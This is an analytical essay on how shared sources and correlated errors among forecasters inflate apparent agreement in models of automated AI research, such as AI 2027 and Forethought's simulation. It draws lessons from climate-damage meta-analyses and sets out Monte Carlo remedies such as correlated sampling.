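Suppose eight researchers estimate how fast a fully automated laboratory would work, and each is typically wrong by a factor of 3. If their errors are independent, their geometric average is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the correlation c between their errors is 0.5, the average is typically wrong by a factor of 2.3, and adding a million more researchers would only reduce this to 2.2.

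Adding an expert whose estimates are less correlated with the others' can therefore help more than adding a more accurate one. If two experts' past estimates each had a correlation of 0.6 with the truth and 0.8 with each other, the average of their estimates has a correlation of 0.63 with the truth. For two slightly less accurate experts, with correlations of 0.55 with the truth and 0.3 with each other, the average has a correlation of 0.68 with the truth.

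### Why experts make the same errors

Experts' judgments are correlated partly because experts usually work from similar data, have similar training and hear one another's opinions. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models each expert's judgment as a weighted average of several pieces of information plus random error. In this model, agreement between experts usually depended more on how closely the pieces of information were correlated than on how similarly the experts weighted them.

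In a test of the model, 16 self-described experts in fantasy baseball judged the value of players from a few statistics. Among those who saw four statistics, the average correlation between two experts' judgments was 0.77 when the statistics had an average correlation of 0.49; the model had predicted 0.85. When the statistics had an average correlation of 0.74, the average correlation between judgments was 0.88, and the model had predicted 0.92.

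Benchmark scores, time horizons and company revenues have risen together, so two AI researchers can disagree about which matters most and still reach similar forecasts. Their evidence may also overlap, a problem that *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses. If two researchers each base an estimate on ten past projects, and eight of the projects are the same, together they have evidence from 12 projects instead of 20.

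The overlap also grows because Kokotajlo and Lifland polled friends, Forethought interviewed professional contacts, and people who take automated research seriously are more willing to answer. The modellers know one another as well. Forethought thanks Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt for feedback on its simulation, and Kokotajlo for help with a diagram. Epoch AI thanks Greenblatt and Kokotajlo for their comments on GATE. Outside comments help catch mistakes, but reviewers who use the same sources as the modeller are unlikely to notice an error in those sources. The modellers do still disagree. By default, GATE lets software become at most 10,000 times as efficient as today, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider far too low, while Davidson's Full Takeoff Model allows a trillion times.

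### The 25-fold speedup in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on a 25-fold speedup from superhuman AI researchers after two of their three methods had, to their surprise, converged at 26 and 24. The two methods multiply the following factors:

| Factor | Method that gave 26 | Method that gave 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7, from a Slack poll about compute | 5, from Forethought's interviews |
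| 30 times as many researchers | 3, from brainstorming | already included |
| Converting overall progress to software progress | not needed | 2 |
| Making every researcher as good as the best | 2.5, from a poll of eight friends | 2.5, from the same poll |
| Less diversity among AI researchers | about 0.5, a guess | left out |

The shared factor of 2.5 is the square root of the friends' median answer, 6.25. The friends had compared the best researchers with median ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that starting from today's mix of staff would capture only half of the gain, so they took the square root.

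The agreement between the methods is no evidence that 2.5 is right, because they would have agreed equally well if the friends had given a different answer. An answer of 4, which was the modellers' own guess before the poll, would have made the factor 2 and the two results 21 and 19. An answer of 16 would have made the results 42 and 38.

Without the shared factor, the methods give about 10.4 and 9.6, so some agreement remains. Judging by the modellers' 90% intervals, the shared factor alone creates an error correlation of only about 0.2, which makes the two methods about as informative as 1.7 independent ones. But the same two people adjusted the poll results and guessed the missing factors, which this calculation leaves out. The intuition that led them to reject the third method's result of 417 may also have influenced those adjustments and guesses.

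The match is also closer than such rough methods should produce. If the intervals are right, even unbiased methods would give results within 8% of each other only about one time in 18, so any innocent explanation depends largely on luck.

The adjustment with the largest effect lowered the Slack poll's median for the speed of research with a tenth of the compute from 60% to 40%. The table repeats their calculation for several values and leaves all the later factors unchanged:

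| Speed with a tenth of the compute | Where the value comes from | Speedup from researchers who are 30 times as fast | Final speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | lowest answer in the poll | 2.8 | 10 |
| 40% | the modellers' adjusted value | 7.7 | 29 |
| 50% | median without the answer about theoretical research | 10.8 | 40 |
| 60% | median of the poll | 14 | 52 |
| 100% | the answer about theoretical research | 30 | 111 |

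The second row gives 29 instead of 26 because the arithmetic error described earlier made the starting point 7 instead of 7.7.

With the unadjusted median, the method's result doubles to 52 and no longer agrees with 24. The adjustment was probably in the right direction, so this doesn't make 52 a better estimate, but the size of the adjustment is a guess.

The two modellers also disagreed about whether to allow for AI's ability to work without sleep. Lifland would have raised the starting point from 7 to about 10, which would have made the result 37. Kokotajlo preferred to keep it at 7, partly because he didn't want to extrapolate the poll any further.

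The poll of eight friends also affects the estimate for the next milestone, a superintelligent AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland squared the friends' median answer for research taste alone, 3.25, to get a factor of about 10. They multiplied 25 by this factor to get a speedup of 250, which therefore relies on the same eight people's answers twice.

### How values travel between models

Four months after AI 2027 appeared, Forethought published its own estimate of how much its company with 30 fast copies of each researcher would speed up software progress. It considered six approaches:

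| Approach | Speedup | Original source |
|---|---|---|
| Ask researchers for the overall speedup | 10 | Forethought's five interviewees |
| Ask them about separate gains and multiply | 28 | the same five interviewees |
| Estimate the effect of less compute per researcher | 21 | AI 2027's Slack poll and adjustments |
| List specific gains | 5 for weaker AI, 417 for stronger AI | Kokotajlo and Lifland's judgment |
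| Imagine a company with fewer, slower researchers | no number | a thought experiment explored by Greenblatt and Lifland |
| Use a simple economic model | 15 | assumed values for λ and labour's weight |

These approaches have far less independent evidence behind them than you would expect from the list. Two use the same interviews, which Kokotajlo and Lifland had already used to get their figure of 24. Two more come from Kokotajlo and Lifland, and Lifland also helped develop the thought experiment. Forethought's final median of 8 is lower than most of the results, so Forethought didn't simply average them.

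Forethought's paper also does not mention that the modellers adjusted the poll's median. It reports that researchers expected to make 40% slower progress with a tenth of the compute, which matches the poll's median of 60% of present speed. But the speedup of 21 comes from the modellers' adjusted value, 40% of present speed. The unadjusted value would give a speedup of about 42.

The returns to research effort, r, have a similar history. Davidson's best guess in 2022 was 2. In 2025, he and his colleagues at Forethought argued that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. In their later simulation, they lowered the median for r to 1.2. Forethought acknowledges that both papers draw heavily on Epoch AI's 2024 estimates, and the calculation behind 1.2 starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. Ho and Whitfill later updated that estimate using the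 same method, and the policy paper by Chan and colleagues cited the updated results. Someone who found an r above 1 in all these papers could easily mistake estimates based on a few shared data sets for a broad consensus.

Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at an r of about 4 by a different route:

1. They assumed that AI would match a median researcher after the equivalent of 10 years of human research at the 2025 pace.
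2. They assumed that people would need another 5 years to create an AI as good as the best researcher. This raises cumulative research by half, or 0.6 doublings.
3. They took the resulting gain in the speed of progress to be about fivefold, based on their survey. That is 2.3 doublings.
4. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives about 4.

If people needed 10 more years instead of 5, r would be 2.3. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that this is close to Davidson's 2, but the comparison is weak support because their number depends on an assumed length of time and on another use of their survey.

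The parallelization exponent λ has even less evidence behind it. The Full Takeoff Model uses 0.7, Forethought's simulation uses 0.6 and the AI Futures Model uses about 0.5. Their rough agreement is weaker evidence because Davidson worked on two of the three models. All three values are also higher than the measurements from computer chess and from the meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves.

Kwa describes the assumptions in METR's simpler model as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". For example, his projection of compute growth after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. He notes that his choice of 0 for ρ, which determines how well labour can replace compute, falls within the AI Futures Project's plausible range. He also says his colleague David Rein would raise the lower end of the range for the slowness of automation from 1.5 to 2.1.

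Kwa finds that the AI Futures Model's conclusions still hold when he simplifies it. This shows that an early date for automated research doesn't depend on the time horizon trend or on a separate treatment of research taste, but it doesn't confirm the values that the two models share. Kwa also expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. He bases this on experiments with variations of the AI Futures Model, which would probably all be wrong if its basic equation were wrong.

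### Separating new evidence from recycled estimates

An estimate counts as new evidence if it could have come out differently while all the older sources stayed the same. Ho and Whitfill's calculation from OpenAI's staff and compute meets this condition, as do METR's trials and the measurements in its assessment of Anthropic. Forethought's speedup of 21 does not, because anyone who repeats the calculation with the same poll and adjustments will get 21 again. Some work is mixed, such as Tadepalli's, which combined a recent estimate of how quickly AI became cheaper to run with three estimates of training efficiency.

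Counting papers instead of data sets can change a conclusion. Suppose three papers estimate r at 1.4 from the same data, and a fourth uses new data and gets 0.5. The geometric mean of the four estimates is 1.08, which implies that progress would accelerate after full automation. Counting each data set once lowers the mean to 0.84, which implies that progress would slow down.

A recycled estimate can still add new arguments, as Forethought's did when it adjusted Epoch AI's estimate of r for scarce compute and improvements in capability. A modeller should take those arguments into account without counting the underlying data twice. To make this possible, a published parameter table would need to list the original data behind each value, every adjustment and who made it.

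### How climate economists handle duplicates

Climate economists had the same problem when they pooled studies of how much global warming would cost the world economy. Many of the studies updated or reused earlier ones. In a 2013 analysis by William Nordhaus, for example, five of the 13 studies were his own.

In 2017, Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner removed duplicates from a collection of 43 estimates of climate damage, leaving 26. They dropped an estimate if its author had published a newer one using the same method, or if it relied on another estimate in the collection. This raised the average damage from 6.3% to 9.5% of world output. Older studies tended to find less damage, and later authors had reused them repeatedly. Removing duplicates also increased the statistical uncertainty, because the repeated values had made the evidence look more precise than it was. However, the effect of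 duplication was statistically significant only when they left out estimates for warming above 4°C.

Howard and Sterner (2026), in *Methodology Matters*, have since expanded the collection to 105 estimates from 38 studies. They still remove duplicates, and they divide each study's weight among its estimates so that a study doesn't gain influence by reporting many results. Under this rule, Forethought's two speedups from the same five interviews would each get half the weight of an independent estimate.

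Removing duplicates hasn't ended the disagreement. For 3°C of warming, Howard and Sterner put total damage at 12.5% to 18.5% of world output. They report that a 2024 analysis by Barrage and Nordhaus gives 3.1% to 9.0%. *Between Two Worlds* (2022) discusses an earlier case in which Nordhaus's Nobel Prize paper used two completely different damage estimates, even though both came from meta-analyses. Results still depend on which studies economists include and how they adjust for differences in method.

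Climate research also shows how errors in one widely used source can affect other estimates. According to The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change*, a group of central banks and financial supervisors used one study's unusually high projections to assess financial risk. Economists then found errors in its data, and the study was retracted. Howard and Sterner had included it among the 38 studies in their analysis. When they replaced its estimates with those of a later paper, their figure for damage at 3°C, including effects on economic growth but not catastrophes, fell by almost a third, from 9.2% to 6.3%.

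A modeller of AI progress could run the same check by removing one source at a time. For example, removing the poll of eight friends would take away one of the main inputs to AI 2027's speedups of 25 and 250 and its r of 4.

### Whether experts agree because they are right

Experts can also agree because they know the answer. Two good doctors will often make the same diagnosis, and that is no reason to discount their opinions. The c in Clemen and Winkler's formula is the correlation between experts' errors, which can be low even when their answers are similar.

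An analyst who has enough questions with known answers can separate the two explanations. If two experts' answers each correlate with the truth at v, and their errors are independent, their answers will correlate with each other at v². For v = 0.7, that is 0.49. If the answers correlate at 0.8 instead, the experts must share errors.

Broomell and Budescu considered whether accuracy alone could explain why experts agree. They calculated the lowest correlation between two experts compatible with a given level of accuracy. In their examples, this minimum was never above 0.5, and the correlation their model predicted was always at least halfway from the minimum to 1, so the simulated experts agreed much more than their accuracy required. Because these experts had assumed characteristics, the result shows that shared information can create a lot of additional agreement, but not how much of it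 exists among AI researchers.

Nobody can calculate v for the speed of a fully automated laboratory, but experts' errors on related questions can provide evidence about it. If the people who give high estimates for such a laboratory also overestimate the effect of today's AI tools, their agreement about the laboratory deserves less trust. If more developers with the same misconception about AI's effect had joined METR's 2025 trial, their average estimate would have become more precise but no more accurate.

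Another test is to ask people with different backgrounds. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch how long it would take to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. The forecasters' combined estimate was 11.5 years for people working without AI's help and 1 year with it, which implies an average speedup of about 12. The modellers' own medians, 19 years and 0.3 years, imply a speedup of about 63. Only three forecasters answered, and they may have allowed for delays that the model leaves out. Still, the gap suggests that the close agreement between 26 and 24 understates how much informed people disagree.

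Researchers could also test directly for copying by showing a random half of the AI experts they survey the published speedup figure of 25 before asking for their estimates. If that half gave answers closer to 25, the experts' agreement in ordinary surveys probably comes partly from what they have read. If both halves gave the same answers, the experts might still share other sources or have already seen the figure. Finding out whether the experts are right would require measuring the speedup, for example by giving similar research teams different amounts of AI labour and compute.

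## How input errors pass into model outputs

When a simulation combines many uncertain inputs, independent errors partly cancel out while a shared bias accumulates, as in the earlier example of a speedup broken into five factors. Correlated inputs tend to be too high together or too low together, which widens the range of results even if there is no bias.

### Five factors multiplied together

Suppose a modeller estimates a speedup by multiplying five independent factors, each with a lognormal distribution and a 90% range from half its median to double. The variances of the factors' logarithms add up, so the product's 90% range is √5 times as wide as one factor's on a logarithmic scale. The product therefore ranges from its median divided by 2^√5, or about 4.7, to its median multiplied by the same number.

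If every pair of factors has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the sum is 15 times that of one factor instead of 5 times. The range is then 2^√15, or about 15 times either side of the median. If the factors are independent but each is 20% too high, the whole result is 1.2^5, or about 2.5 times, too high. The table shows the results relative to the correct median:

| Percentile of the result | Independent factors | Correlation of 0.5 | Independent, each 20% too high |
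|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 75th | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 95th | 4.7 | 15 | 12 |
| 99th | 9 | 45 | 22 |

Ignoring the correlation leaves the median accurate but makes the 99th percentile a fifth of its correct value. *Improvements on the Development of Correlated Input Variables for Monte Carlo Simulation* (Henke, 2021) describes the same pattern in cost estimates, where the error generally grows with distance from the median.

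The bias is harder to notice because the correct value, 1, is at about the 17th percentile of the biased distribution, well inside its 90% range. The modeller would see no sign of the bias in the output.

Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied a list of this kind to get a speedup of 417, which they rejected. Their 90% interval of 130 to 1,900 is about what you get by combining the ranges for the separate factors if the factors are independent. If the factors had correlations of 0.5 with each other, the interval would be about 27 to 6,500. Some correlation is likely, because several of the factors are ways to get more out of scarce compute. Someone who overestimates the gain from smaller experiments may well overestimate the gain from better-designed ones too.

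### Probabilities near a threshold

Many headline results are probabilities that some quantity exceeds a threshold, such as the probability that r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Suppose r has a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms, which gives a 90% range from 0.44 to 2.3 times the median. The chance that r exceeds 1 is then 33% if the median is 0.8 and 64% if it is 1.2.

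The same 1.5-fold change would matter little further from the threshold. Moving the median of r from 2.4 to 3.6 raises the chance that r exceeds 1 only from 96% to 99.5%. But most published estimates of r for AI are close enough to 1 that a moderate error could change the conclusion, and Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for limited compute by itself lowers r by a factor of three.

The threshold also depends on the form of the equation. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that in the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. But if software efficiency A follows dA/dt = A · log(A), it grows faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. This could happen if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, although Forethought considers the range of equations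 that behave this way narrow.

Growth can approach infinity in finite time only if the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. If building each new generation of AI always takes at least a month, for example, no value of r can produce such growth. Drawing thousands of values of r would not reveal this limit, because every draw uses the same equation.

### Errors that grow and errors that hardly matter

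A feedback loop enlarges an error in r because each improvement changes how quickly the next one arrives. The table uses the equation from Forethought's simulation, with an exponent on labour of 0.3, and keeps r constant. It shows the pace of progress relative to the start:

| Doublings of software efficiency | Pace if r = 0.8 | Pace if r = 1.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
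| 20 | 0.35 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 4 | 32 |

A 1.5-fold difference in r becomes a 32-fold difference in pace. The effect is smaller in the full simulation, because a higher r moves software toward its ceiling faster, and r falls as software approaches that ceiling.

An error in the initial speedup doesn't grow in this way. Doubling the initial speedup makes everything in Forethought's simulation happen twice as fast.

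AI 2027's forecast contains a more extreme example. As in their estimate of r, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed 10 years' worth of human research to match a median researcher and x more years to match the best one. They also assumed that the next milestone, a superintelligent AI researcher, would require twice as many further doublings of cumulative research. Without AI's help, this takes:

years = (10 + x)³/100 - (10 + x)

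An x of 1 gives 2.3 years, an x of 5 gives 19 and an x of 25 gives 394, so a 25-fold range in the input becomes a 170-fold range in the output. The next step, to superintelligence in all fields, multiplies the uncertainty again. The 80% interval for that step runs from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years of human research, and the modellers think the upper end is probably too high.

By contrast, labour's weight in research input has little effect on the date in METR's simpler model, because labour and compute both grow quickly. If labour rises 100-fold and compute 50-fold, research input rises 54-fold with a labour weight of 0.12 and 64-fold with a weight of 0.35. Kwa found that the date depends most on β, which sets how quickly improvements get harder to find, and on how slowly automation proceeds.

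Whether an input matters also depends on which output the modeller reports. Davidson raised the upper limit on how far AI's learning efficiency could exceed a human's from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. The chance of compressing at least three years of AI progress into one hardly changed, because software would usually still be far from its ceiling after three years of progress. But the chance of compressing ten years into one rose from roughly 15% to roughly 25%.

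### How modellers draw their inputs

Kwa draws parameters from independent triangular distributions, which makes extreme combinations very rare. He finds that 99% automation of AI research would arrive after 2036 only if automation were slow and β were high. If the distributions are symmetric, the slowness parameter exceeds 3.6 in about 10% of draws and β exceeds 0.9 in about 4%. Both happen in only 0.4% of independent draws, but could happen in up to 4% if the two parameters were strongly correlated.

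The correlation could also be negative. If modellers overestimate how fast software efficiency has grown, they will also overestimate how much improvement automation requires. They will underestimate β too, because progress will seem to have stayed fast despite that improvement. The first error makes the predicted date later and the second makes it earlier, so drawing the parameters independently could make the range of dates too wide.

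Forethought calculated β from r and the labour exponent, but it could have drawn β and the labour exponent independently and calculated r. If β had a log-uniform distribution from a third of its median to three times its median, the range for r would widen from 0.4–3.6 to 0.2–7.2. The chance that r exceeds 1 would stay at 58%, so the choice affects the extremes much more than the headline result.

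A more serious problem is that several of Forethought's inputs depend on labour's weight in research input. Under its median assumptions, a weight of one half gives an initial speedup of 15 in its economic calculation, a labour exponent of 0.3 and an r of 1.2. If the weight were one third and nothing else changed, all three would fall, to about 6, 0.2 and 0.8. Drawing these inputs independently pairs a high initial speedup with a low r as often as with a high one, which makes very fast and very slow outcomes too rare.

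If weaker AI systems find the easy improvements first, as Forethought suggests, the correlation would be the opposite, with a larger speedup going with a lower r. Forethought's estimate of an 18% chance of compressing ten years of progress into one could therefore be too low or too high.

In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland used their judgment to set a correlation of 0.8 between the time people would need to turn a superhuman coder into a superhuman researcher and the time they would need to get from a median AI researcher to a superhuman one. These periods overlap, so a strong correlation makes sense, but nothing in the forecast shows why it should be 0.8 instead of 0.5.

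They also treated their progress multipliers as exact, for lack of time. One method gave a 90% interval of 8 to 139 for the multiplier of 25. With a multiplier of 8, the same research would take about three times as long as with 25.

In the later AI Futures Model, runs with early automation tend to have faster progress afterwards, partly because progress in coding is correlated with progress in research taste. About 17% of all runs have a feedback loop from research taste at least as strong as AI 2027's, compared with 35% of the runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure that earlier automation should go with faster progress rather than slower. If automation comes later, companies will have more compute by then, which could speed up the progress that follows.

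### Adjustments after the run

Modellers often change a forecast after seeing the model's output. In December 2025, Kokotajlo moved all his dates back by one year and widened the range in both directions. Lifland delayed his median date for full coding automation and moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. But he raised from 43% to 60% the chance that superintelligence would follow within three years, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

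This kind of adjustment is reasonable when the model omits an important process, since no distribution over its inputs can make up for the omission. But a modeller who has already widened the input distributions to allow for unknown mistakes should not also widen the output for the same reason, because that would count the same uncertainty twice.

Lifland defends his adjustments partly by pointing to the April 2025 model, whose forecast he had also adjusted to a later date. He later thought his date looked more accurate than the model's. He based this judgment on a newer model he had helped build, not on the arrival of the milestone.

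Publishing an adjustment beside the raw output, as Lifland did, is better than changing an input until the output looks right, because readers who disagree with the adjustment can undo it.

### The dispute over false precision

When Davidson presented Forethought's simulation online, a reader objected that it was far more detailed than the evidence could justify. For one input, Forethought put the possible gain from fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm at 3-fold to 30-fold. The reader asked why the upper limit was not 300-fold or 3 million-fold, and worried that people would mistake equations and a Monte Carlo simulation for evidence about the size of an intelligence explosion.

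Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code and that most of the paper's length came from estimating the inputs. He said he had to give ranges anyway, so running a simulation added no complexity to the estimates. The simulation showed what the ranges implied and let other people try their own. He agreed that the limits on software were especially uncertain and that his range for them was probably too narrow. He added warnings to the paper and removed the word "exactly" from its description of how large an explosion it forecast.

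Davidson is right that leaving out the simulation would not have improved the forecast. A reader who checked his list of possible gains found that the upper limits added up to 14 orders of magnitude, not the 12 he had stated. Nobody could have found that mistake in an unexplained guess. But few readers check a long paper this carefully, and a probability such as 18% looks like a measurement to someone who sees only the summary. Forethought's rounding to one significant figure helps, but someone who reads "about 20%" still can't tell that one of the main inputs is largely guesswork.

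An inaccurate input has little effect on a result if the model hardly depends on it, as with labour's weight in Kwa's model. A third reader's argument that a result can only be as accurate as its least accurate input is therefore too strong. It applies better to Forethought's estimates of ten or more years of compressed progress, which depend heavily on the ceiling.

### Remedies and their costs

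Correlated sampling deals with inputs that vary together. Vose Software's *Rank order correlation and correlation matrices* describes a technique that Iman and Conover invented in 1982. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Draw values for each input separately, from whatever distribution the modeller has chosen.
2. Draw a second set of numbers that have the desired correlations.
3. Rearrange the values of each input so that their order matches the order of the second set.

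Sampling inputs with correlations changes which values occur together but leaves each input's own distribution the same. The modeller has to choose a correlation for each pair of inputs, and a model with 8 parameters has 28 pairs, while one with 33 has 528. If the modeller knows the common cause of a correlation, it is better to sample that cause and calculate the inputs from it. For example, Forethought could sample labour's weight first and then use it to calculate the initial speedup, the labour exponent and r.

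Another way to preserve the connections between inputs is to run each expert's full set of values separately. Suppose one expert expects an initial speedup of 16 and an r of 0.6, while another expects a speedup of 4 and an r of 2. The first expects a sudden jump that fades, and the second expects a slow start that accelerates. Drawing each input from a random expert would combine a speedup of 16 with an r of 2 in a quarter of the runs, although neither expert expects that combination. Running the sets separately requires much more work from each expert, who must estimate every input. In AI 2027, Kokotajlo chose some parameters and Lifland chose others because they didn't have time to estimate all of them independently. Separate runs also don't remove any bias that the experts share.

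Wider priors reduce overconfidence but make the results less informative. In the earlier threshold example, doubling the standard deviation moves the two probabilities from 33% and 64% to 41% and 57%. With a wide enough prior, both probabilities approach 50% almost regardless of the evidence. Wide ranges in a model with strong feedback can also produce absurd extremes, such as the million years in AI 2027.

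Modellers can also report separate results for each source of evidence. Epoch AI's website for Davidson's Full Takeoff Model does something similar by including a second Monte Carlo analysis with a more aggressive distribution for the compute that full automation requires. The table applies the idea to r, using the same standard deviation of 0.5 throughout:

| Evidence | Median r | Chance that r exceeds 1 |
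|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.32 | 1% |
| Ho and Whitfill, language-model papers, adjusted for constant compute | 0.63 | 18% |
| Forethought, computer vision with adjustments | 1.2 | 64% |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's data if only near-frontier experiments count | 1.3 | 70% |

The average probability is 38%, but none of the four sources supports a figure near that. The two OpenAI rows differ only in which experiments they count. A table like this makes it harder to quote a single headline number, and readers may choose the row they prefer.
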